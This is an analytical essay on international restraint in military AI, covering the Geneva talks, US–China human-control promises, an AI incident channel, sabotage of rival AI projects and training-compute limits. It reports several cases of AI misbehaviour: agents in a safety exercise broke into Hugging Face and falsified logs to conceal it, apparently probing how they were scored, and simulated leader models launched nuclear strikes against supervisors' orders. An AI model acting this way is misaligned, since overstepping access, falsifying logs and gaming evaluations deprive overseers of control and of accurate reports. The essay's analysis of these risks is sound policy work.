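Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, in Geneva since 2014. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 the governments adopted eleven non-binding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use autonomous weapons. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

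Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the convention's seventh review conference ended before dawn on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. A large majority wanted a binding treaty, and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed to negotiate it within a year. Russia objected, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, adds that the United States also opposed binding rules and that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate".

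Under the compromise, government experts have two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding treaty remained open, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the parties have agreed for the first time in 12 years of discussion to work on an instrument, but any one of them, including those developing the weapons, can still block it.

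The experts' work could matter even if they never produce a treaty. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference said the experts would try to establish which weapons humanitarian law already rules out and which ones states could regulate. If they agree on that division, states could treat it as a focal point, as some did with the 1925 protocol on gas. Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate elsewhere. After the same convention produced only weak rules on land mines in 1996, campaigners and sympathetic governments did so and had a complete ban within two years. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and they would probably also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons that the 163 states negotiated by themselves.

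### A sentence about nuclear weapons

The United States and China have agreed on one sentence about military AI, which affirms the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to it when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They signed nothing, but the White House and the Chinese foreign ministry each included the sentence in its summary of the meeting.

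China had declined to join the Seoul blueprint two months earlier, though the blueprint contained a similar promise. One possible reason is that the blueprint asked for human control over every action critical to *informing* a nuclear decision and to carrying it out, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision. A president who ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles would not have broken the Lima promise. This gap matters because armed forces want AI mainly for processing information. Fujimoto and Benz describe a Pentagon plan to connect the sensors and command systems of all the American services, with AI analysing the data for commanders. The plan also calls for links to nuclear command.

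The habit of keeping people in control of nuclear launches is older than today's AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to order a retaliatory strike if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Its designers considered making it fully automatic but kept a small crew of officers in a bunker to make the final decision, according to *The Dead Hand*, a history by the journalist David Hoffman. The Soviet leadership presumably did this out of caution, because it did not trust a machine with that decision, and no other country was offering anything in return.

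Governments have similar reasons for caution about newer machines. Fujimoto and Benz cite experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five models in one study escalated conflicts, and a few runs ended in violent or nuclear attacks. In a study of 12 later models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These were games, and developers have since replaced all those models, but the results make it less likely that a government would want to hand the decision to a machine. Both sides therefore give up little by agreeing to the Lima sentence, and neither could tell if the other broke it.

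### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials held one meeting on AI under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi discussed AI in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The two governments held the first session of a new dialogue in September, during trade talks in New York and Washington. When Xi's state visit ended that week, they announced that they would hold another session by the end of November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

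The American and Chinese statements agree on substance but use different terms. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls the subject artificial intelligence. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry would say only that it respected the American wording. The Trump administration uses the term to mean AI in general, including systems already in service, not only hypothetical systems far beyond human ability.

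Neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government has published rules for the channel. Two days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify what counted as an incident, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after a warning.

Experts interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. Triolo's threshold might lead to frequent calls between the two governments.

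The United States and the Soviet Union set a written threshold in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. That threshold was easier to define than one for AI, because nuclear detonations are rare and conspicuous. An AI agent that has broken into a network may be hard to tell from a human hacker, even for the company that runs it. OpenAI says its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, and that it did not realise they were probably responsible until 20 July.

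Companies run the most advanced American models, so the US government can warn China only about what those companies tell it. Triolo told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major developers to report serious incidents. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to report some of these incidents to a state office, which does not run a channel to China.

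Triolo also thought the channel would need its own technical staff. The dialogue is part of the trade talks led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both men can reach their presidents quickly, but neither runs a computer-security agency or an army. Naval officers, by contrast, have run the incidents-at-sea reviews since 1972. The two governments also promised in September to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Some AI warnings might be better sent to soldiers.

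A warning could still fail to reassure the other side. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued that without a shared idea of how to respond, one side might mistake a technical accident for an attack. A government whose hackers have been caught could also use the channel to blame an AI system that had got out of control, and the other side would struggle to disprove it. If governments made that excuse often, they would be less likely to believe each other's true warnings.

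### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account differs, as the table shows.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
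|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Both leaders affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | An AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Both leaders agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved | Xi said both sides should ensure that AI always remains under human control |

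The Shenzhen talks do not seem to have produced an agreed text on AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Trump, Xi and Putin did publish a declaration that day, but it was about nuclear war.

Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on Xinhua, presents the remark about human control as something Xi urged, without saying that Trump agreed or mentioning military operations. The phrase wasn't new, since the foreign minister, Wang Yi, had told American visitors in October that the two countries should keep AI development under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

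Bessent may have been describing an American proposal that Xi accepted in general terms. On 10 November, Bessent had said he expected the talks to cover ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as well as tests of advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's summary of the plans for the dialogue had listed neither subject. Xi may also have agreed to the whole limit, and his government may have preferred not to publish it. Outsiders have to guess from what one side disclosed, as they did with the secret understandings over Cuba, though here the disclosure came within a day.

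Bessent described more than one limit in a single interview. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, and that no major operation should begin without a human involved. The first limit would require human involvement when a drone chooses a single target, while the others would let the drone choose alone if a person had ordered the operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", because an officer who approves hundreds of machine-selected targets in an hour is involved but may not be in control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people.

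Udinmwen (2026) wrote on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The White House did not answer questions about it from The Epoch Times, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. At a press conference on 20 November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" with China but did not describe them.

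### Are these the beginnings of real limits?

Sceptics can point out that the promises have required no sacrifice. Neither government seems to have planned to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. Where a limit would restrict weapons that armed forces want, as in Geneva, the United States and Russia have resisted making it binding. Bessent said that the Shenzhen understanding had nothing to do with competition, and Trump said at his press conference that "whoever wins SI wins". In September, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Because this restraint requires so little sacrifice, it is also weak evidence of a customary rule.

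The Shenzhen understanding is very unlikely to be legally binding either. Trump's public remarks were too vague to create an obligation. Bessent was more specific, but a treasury secretary has no authority to commit his country on military operations.

People who see these promises as a start usually make modest claims for them. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control on AI and recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and contact without limiting weapons. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic aim was to start discussing how each country sees the risks. Melanie Sisson of Brookings did not expect a breakthrough but thought a modest agreement could support later ones. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that September's results might already be close to the most that relations between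 the countries allow.

A promise that requires no sacrifice today may become useful when circumstances change. If faster missiles left a president only a few minutes to respond, some planners would want to automate retaliation, and their opponents at home and abroad could cite the Lima sentence. That sentence sets a clear limit, and each government published it in the same words. The Shenzhen understanding is later and broader, but it is currently weaker because it has neither advantage.

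The incident channel is more likely to become a formal agreement, for the same reasons as the notices of missile launches. A government loses little by warning a rival about an accident, and each side would gain from being warned. Each could also judge the other's good faith, because it would sometimes discover incidents the other had failed to report. But the channel is not a limit, because both governments could use it faithfully without giving up any system or plan.

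The United States may limit military AI in its own law before it agrees on a limit with China, much as Congress once barred anti-satellite tests for as long as Moscow refrained from them. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills intended to preserve human accountability and judgment in the use of military AI, but Congress has not passed them.

The next opportunity for a text was the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, where Trump and Xi expected to meet for the fourth time that year. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington was cutting back the summit's agenda and treating it largely as a setting for the two leaders' meeting. As of late November, neither government had said that AI would be on the agenda.

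## Could states come to refrain from sabotaging each other's AI projects?

The promises that the United States and China have made about AI mostly concern their own systems, and neither government has publicly promised to leave the other's AI projects alone. AI sabotage means a state deliberately disabling or degrading a rival's AI project, by cyber or physical means. Some strategists want every state to fear such sabotage, rather than have a norm against it, because they think this would make the world safer.

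### MAIM and the ladder of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the research group Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state racing to build AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else would put its rivals at its mercy if it succeeded and endanger everyone if it lost control of the AI, so its rivals would rather sabotage the project than wait. A government that expects sabotage has a reason not to start, much as fear of retaliation discourages a nuclear first strike. They think MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, although nobody has agreed to it.

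The table sets out the steps a saboteur could take, with a rough estimate of what the victim could learn.

| Step | Example | Would the victim notice? | Could the victim prove who did it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages | Often not | Sometimes, after a long investigation |
| Theft of a model | Copying its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour | Often not | Sometimes |
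| Covert tampering | Corrupting training data, making chips fail more often | Perhaps only as poor results | Rarely |
| Open cyberattack | Shutting down a data centre's cooling or power | Yes | With difficulty |
| Physical attack | Firing missiles at a data centre or its power plant | At once | Usually |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening targets unrelated to AI | At once | Usually |

Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is relatively easy. They argue that no defence can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and raise the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still sabotage it.

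MAIM relies on threats of sabotage, but it would also need some restraint to stay stable, and states would have to leave most AI facilities alone. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear how far they are prepared to escalate, to build data centres far from cities, and to agree not to fortify them, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. They also want states to distinguish projects that threaten the balance of power from data centres that only run everyday services, so that nobody attacks the wrong ones.

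### Where could the line fall?

A ban on all interference would have to include spying, which governments are very unlikely to give up. The 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi left both countries free to spy for national security, and rivals that could not watch each other's AI projects would probably fear those projects more. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI secrets while secretly working for companies in China. A norm against sabotage would not cover this kind of theft, because the company still has what was copied.

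A more promising rule is that a state may look at and copy another state's AI systems but may not alter, disable or destroy them. In Schelling's terms this is a limit of kind, since states need not agree on how much damage is too much. As with other hacking, though, a company that finds an intruder in its network may not be able to tell whether the intruder meant to copy a model or corrupt it.

States could instead rule out only physical attacks, which are much easier to detect. But the UN Charter already prohibits the use of force against another state's territory, so this limit would add little in peacetime. It also would not cover covert tampering, which a government would probably try long before it fired a missile.

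States would also have to define what the rule protects. The same data centre may be used to train a new model, process bank payments and store military files. A rule protecting all data centres would be clearer than one protecting "AI projects", but armies would find it harder to accept in wartime.

### Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher are uncertain whether a system like MAIM would be stable. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt the development of the most advanced AI. They define a project's breakout time as the time it would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. The threat of sabotage can deter a project only if a rival can find and disrupt it within that time.

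Rivals have a fair chance of detecting each other's AI projects while the leading models need many thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. If developers could make advances with only a small amount of extra training on an existing model, rivals might not notice until it was too late. Barnett and Scher also suspect that saboteurs could run out of methods as each side strengthens its defences. AI companies would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments in.

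Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, doubts that the United States or China could carry out a threat to sabotage the other's AI projects. He argues that neither could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and there would be no obvious threshold for attacking. A state that reached superintelligence first could also block the attack. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and might strike because of a misunderstanding.

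Mazarr's point about hundreds of sites is a good argument against trying to destroy a country's whole AI industry. MAIM requires less, since a saboteur might stop one project by cutting the power to a few data centres. Mazarr's point about thresholds is harder to answer, because Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of an escalating series of attacks but do not say exactly which development in a rival's laboratory should trigger each one.

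Covert sabotage also fails as a deterrent when the target mistakes it for an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which gives hackers cover. But a government that blames a software fault for its failed project has not learned that its rival will punish the next one.

Sabotage would be hard to tell apart from ordinary faults. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ordinary faults ruin one large training run in five, that a rival tampers with one run in twenty, and that four out of five tampered runs fail. Out of 100 runs, 4 would fail after tampering and 19 without it, so tampering would cause only about one failure in six. If investigators recognised nine out of ten of the failures caused by tampering, but also saw tampering in one ordinary failure out of ten, about a third of their accusations would be wrong.

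These mistakes would harm a norm against sabotage as much as they would harm MAIM. States that have promised to hold back need to know when a rival has cheated, and they need rivals to believe that they haven't cheated themselves.

Mazarr's alternative comes much closer to a norm. He proposes that the United States and China formally commit themselves not to preempt each other's AI progress, as part of a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He admits there is too little trust for promises to work alone, so each side would also watch the other closely, keep up with it in AI, and disperse, hide and defend its own systems to make them harder to destroy. He thinks MAIM misreads the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first.

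He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would give one country complete dominance, and his case rests partly on this forecast. If he is right, neither side gains much from sabotage. He acknowledges that leaders who expected a sudden breakthrough might attack anyway, but sees no sign that American or Chinese leaders expect one now.

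### Attacks on data centres in the Iran war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The next day Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone exploded near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. It was unclear at first whether Iran had hit the data centres on purpose, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards then said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it did work for the American military, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Amazon declined to comment on that claim.

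Amazon designs each region to survive the loss of one data centre or group of data centres, but the UAE region lost two of its three. The losses disrupted banks, a ride-hailing service and other businesses. More than six months later, the sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*.

CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) counted at least five data centres that Iran or the United States had attacked by August, including the Bahrain site, which Iran hit again in July. Microsoft had reported in 2022 that Russia targeted a Ukrainian government data centre with a cruise missile early in its invasion, although CNN called physical attacks on data centres unique to 2026.

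The United States and Israel also hit data centres in Tehran. In March a strike reportedly damaged one belonging to Bank Sepah, which pays Iran's armed forces (The Yeshiva World, *Airstrike Hits Iranian Military Bank Data Center*). A strike on 5 April came closer to AI sabotage. It hit a data centre at Sharif University of Technology that supported Iran's national AI platform and thousands of other services, according to Iranian media cited in News' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026). Israeli officials reportedly said they were aiming at military research, but Israel had not published detailed evidence about the facilities inside the university, according to Business Today's *Why Iran’s Elite Sharif University of Technology got bombed* (2026).

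None of these attacks fits MAIM well. Iran was not close to building superintelligence, and it struck the Amazon sites to hurt its enemies' armed forces and economies. The Wall Street Journal reported that the damaged Gulf sites were cloud facilities, much smaller than the data centres built for AI.

Iran has threatened the larger sites too. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE, a data centre project for OpenAI and its partners near Abu Dhabi. In November *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reported that Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, had threatened American-linked data centres if Washington ordered new strikes. Rezaei predicted the "greatest economic crisis of the century", but *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen N R, 2026) points out that he offered no evidence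 that Iran could cause one. Iran made these threats to deter bombing, whereas MAIM would use the threat of attack to deter AI development.

The UAE has responded to Iranian drone attacks much as Mazarr would advise. It plans to spread its AI campus over several sites and is considering air defences and underground buildings, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues warn that rivals could read such fortifications as preparation for a dangerous AI project. In satellite images, the fortifications would look the same whether they were built for that reason or to protect against drones.

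There is no public evidence that any government has damaged a rival's leading AI project to slow it down. The United States and China may never have tried, or one of them may have done so undetected. Sabotage has gone unnoticed before. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges for some time before security researchers exposed it in 2010.

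The lack of known attacks does not show that a norm exists. Under the International Law Commission's test for custom, restraint counts only if it is deliberate, and neither government has said that it is holding back. They may have refrained because the other's AI systems did not seem important enough to risk a war over.

### India, Pakistan and the list of nuclear sites

India and Pakistan provide the closest precedent for a promise not to attack a rival's most valuable technology. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor under construction. Over the next few years Pakistan feared that India would bomb its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. According to later accounts, a Pakistani official warned an Indian one that Pakistan would retaliate by attacking the nuclear centre at Trombay, near Mumbai.

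In December 1985 Rajiv Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, and General Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's president, agreed orally not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. The governments signed a written agreement on 31 December 1988, which came into force in January 1991. Each promises not to directly or indirectly take, encourage or join in any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment plants and other places that hold nuclear material.

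Every year on 1 January, India and Pakistan exchange lists giving the latitude and longitude of the nuclear installations they have agreed not to attack. They first did so in 1992. Neither publishes its list, and no inspectors check them. Each side reportedly thought that the other's first list left out an enrichment plant, but they kept exchanging lists and the ban on attacks held.

The agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations has outlasted several crises and a war in 1999. In May 2025 the two countries exchanged missile and drone strikes for four days, after militants killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India had suspended its part in a treaty on sharing river water, and Pakistan had threatened to suspend other agreements. As far as is known, neither attacked a listed nuclear installation. When rumours spread that India had bombed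 Kirana Hills, which many people believe to be a Pakistani nuclear storage site, an Indian air marshal denied it. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported no radiation leak. On 1 January 2026 the governments exchanged their lists of installations as usual.

India and Pakistan's agreement not to attack each other's nuclear sites is another case in which restraint came before the text, since neither side had bombed the other's sites before 1985. It is hard to say how much the agreement has added, because both countries have other reasons to hold back. Both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and either could now answer an attack on a reactor with a much worse attack. Bombing a reactor could also spread radioactive material to the attacker's own people. Where these fears are weaker, states have attacked nuclear sites, as Israel and the United States did in Iran in June 2025.

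A list of data centres could settle the problem of definition, because any site on the list would be protected. Many of the big commercial ones are already easy to find, so naming them would give away little. Governments would be more reluctant to list a secret military project, which is what a rival would most want to know about. The 1988 agreement covers only sites on the two countries' own territory, so a similar agreement between the United States and China would not cover American data centres in the Gulf unless they worded it differently.

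The ban's wording raises another difficulty because it covers actions *aimed at* causing damage. India and Pakistan can usually tell whether someone meant to bomb a reactor, but an attack on an AI project might not be carried out by a person, which could make intent harder to judge.

### When an AI agent breaks in by itself

According to reports summarised by VOA, nearly 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July during an OpenAI safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their actions. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. Nothing public suggests that the American government directed either intrusion.

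METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated the attack on Hugging Face and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the exercise scored them. That motive would be hard for the victim to guess. Investigators who found hundreds of coordinated intruders and false logs in a Chinese laboratory would probably suspect an American intelligence agency.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that AI incidents are either accidents during research or deliberate attacks. A victim may not know for weeks which it has suffered, since even OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' work. The company could share its own records of what the agents did, but the victim would have to trust those records. Hugging Face and Australia had little reason to suspect an American plot, but China would have more.

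A government could also disguise sabotage as an escaped test by using agents built on a commercial model. Or it could use a model from a third country and let that country take the blame.

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing are setting up could help if both sides ask questions before they retaliate, as the American and Soviet navies learned to do. Whether the other side accepts an explanation also depends on what it wants to believe. A government looking for a reason to attack a rival's data centres could treat an escaped AI agent as a deliberate attack, as Churchill treated the stray bombs on London in 1940 when he ordered a raid on Berlin.

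States could avoid some of this by making each government responsible for what agents from its territory do, whether or not anyone intended harm. A 1972 convention already requires a state to pay for damage that its spacecraft cause on the ground, even without fault and even if a company launched them. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid C$3 million. A similar rule for AI agents would give governments a reason to keep their companies' tests contained. A victim could claim compensation without proving sabotage, but it would still have to show where the agents came from, and money would not settle a dispute over a ruined military project.

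### What kind of restraint could last?

A limit on physical attacks has the best prospects, because everyone can see a burning data centre and it is fairly hard to hide who fired the missile. The United States and China probably already observe such a limit as part of their wider reluctance to bomb each other's territory. The Iran war suggests that this restraint would not survive an open conflict, since both sides treated data centres as legitimate targets and neither seems to have faced any special consequences for it.

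A limit on covert tampering would be more useful but much weaker. Victims might not notice a breach and could rarely prove one. A single well-timed act of sabotage could also bring an immediate advantage, and a low chance of being caught does little to deter cheating when the gain is that quick.

A rule against damaging data centres would lose much of its value if developers could train advanced models on computers scattered across many ordinary buildings. A rule against damage by any method would still apply, just as "no gas" covered nerve agents. But AI is making hackers more capable, which could make this broader rule easier to break without getting caught.

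Mutual restraint would be hardest to sustain if one state seemed close to a decisive lead. Its rival might then gain more from one act of sabotage than from years of restraint, and even certain detection would not deter it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) discuss the race to build AI that matches the best humans in every kind of mental work. They think a preventive war is especially plausible if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. The same applies to sabotage, because a government is unlikely to leave a rival's project alone if it believes the project will soon put it at the rival's mercy.

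## Could states come to refrain from bidding for superintelligence?

A government would have much less reason to sabotage a rival's AI project if it knew that the rival was not trying to overpower it. Two states could give each other that assurance by forgoing a superintelligence bid, meaning an attempt to be first to build superintelligence and to gain a decisive lead from it. They would first have to settle which activities to give up. A developer buys chips, trains a model, uses it to help design the next one and starts again. Companies do all of this for ordinary commercial reasons, and satellites cannot detect the intent that would make it a bid. The states would therefore have to give up a particular step in the process.

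### Which step could rivals give up?

"No superintelligence" is a less clear rule than "no gas", because soldiers could recognize gas when they met it, while nobody can say in advance which model would count as superintelligent. A workable line would have to come before superintelligence, and the table compares four candidates.

| Line | Is it clear? | Could a rival see a breach? | Would it last? |
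|---|---|---|---|
| No training run above a fixed size | Yes, once both sides agree how to count | Fairly well, while large runs need thousands of special chips | Only with regular updates, as developers learn to do more with less |
| No AI research on new models without human direction | No, because people can direct the work more or less closely | Hardly at all | Probably, since it does not depend on one technique |
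| No model with a named dangerous ability | Only with an agreed test | Only with access to the model | Uncertain, since abilities can appear unplanned |
| No model above a score on a general test | Yes within one company, less so between companies | Only if developers report honestly | Only while the test captures most progress |

The size of a training run is the easiest of these to measure, because developers can count the calculations it takes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China ban runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². Developers passed 10²⁴ years ago. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, and by 2025 about 30 models had taken more than 10²⁵. Under the agreement, people could keep using these models, but nobody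 could train another above the limit.

The draft would also move any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, into monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000. If each does very roughly a million billion calculations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one.

Rivals would be very unlikely to settle on a training limit of 10²⁴ operations by tacit bargaining, just as they would have been very unlikely to settle on New START's limit of 1,550 warheads that way. The size of the largest training run so far is a more natural focal point, much as SALT II survived as a freeze at existing levels. But satellites could count launchers, whereas developers often keep the size of their training runs secret. Scher and colleagues found confident estimates of training compute for only some models.

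A limit on AI doing AI research would address the danger more directly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns in *When AI builds itself* that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. The number of days is clear, but each developer would know better than anyone else when its wait began and what its models did during it. Waiting would also slow developers down. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

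Governments could instead rule out a named ability, such as designing new weapons. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that such abilities may emerge as a by-product of general progress, so a developer would have to remove or suppress them on purpose. A rival would need to believe both that the models it knows about lack the ability and that no secret models exist. The second would be harder to prove because it is a negative claim.

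OpenAI has proposed thresholds based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, calls perplexity the company's closest approximation of a model's IQ. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. The essay also proposes raising the limits as safety techniques improve, so they would be limits of degree that change over time.

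### How large a prize would break the limit?

Suppose two states agree on a line that each can watch. Rearranging the detection formula from the repeated game gives the largest payoff from cheating, T, that restraint can survive:

**T ≤ R + q × d(R − P)/(1 − d)**

With the same payoffs as before (R = 3 and P = 1) and a weight on the next round, d, of 0.9, this becomes T ≤ 3 + 18q, where q is the chance that the rival notices cheating. Even if the rival is certain to notice, restraint lasts only while T is at most 21, seven times the payoff from a round of mutual restraint. If the rival has an even chance of noticing, the limit is 12. Lasting dominance over every other state would presumably be worth far more than either figure. If states are more patient, with d = 0.99, the limit rises to 201 when cheating is certain to be noticed, but a large enough prize would still exceed it.

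However, a bidder cannot be sure of winning or of controlling what it builds. The next table uses invented values of 100 for winning, 1 for a failed bid, and −1,000 for losing control of the system.

| What the bidder expects | Value of the bid | At or below 21? |
|---|---|---|
| Certain success | 100 | No |
| One chance in five of winning | 20.8 | Yes, just |
| Success, but with a 5% risk of losing control | 45 | No |
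| Success, but with a 10% risk of losing control | −10 | Yes |
| A 12-month project that the rival has an 11% chance of finding and stopping each month | 25.5 | No |
| The same project over 24 months | 7.0 | Yes |

On these numbers, a government that put the risk of losing control above about 7% would do better to hold back. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and they themselves think disaster far more likely. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk depends on who builds the technology and how, and that the right choices can make the risk very small. A leader who shares Amodei's view and considers the rival careless has a reason to build the system first. Amodei also writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build it before others do.

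Fear of losing control also restrains states only if each side expects the other to hold back. An uncontrolled system would endanger both countries, whichever built it. A government convinced that its rival will bid anyway cannot escape that danger by abstaining, and may decide it would rather be the one in charge.

A small lead makes a bid less likely to succeed. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company could catch up within about six months if the United States paused alone. A rival that close could probably respond to a bid before the leader turned its advantage into dominance. The leader would also have to make nuclear retaliation survivable, which Patell and Guest consider technically demanding. But any delay uses up a larger share of a small lead. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely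 more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

Early warning helps only if the rival can act on it. In the last two rows of the table, the rival stops any project it finds. If the rival could only watch, the bidder would finish anyway.

The formula also assumes that the rival can still punish a bidder that has succeeded. Patell and Guest observe that a state with a decisive advantage might outgrow the international system and care little how others treated it. It would then lose nothing if its rival stopped holding back, and any T above 3 would make a bid worthwhile. The model has only two players. A US–Chinese limit would leave a third country free to bid, as the nuclear testing moratorium left France free to test, and the bidder might be a US or Chinese company rather than either government.

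### What have companies given up so far?

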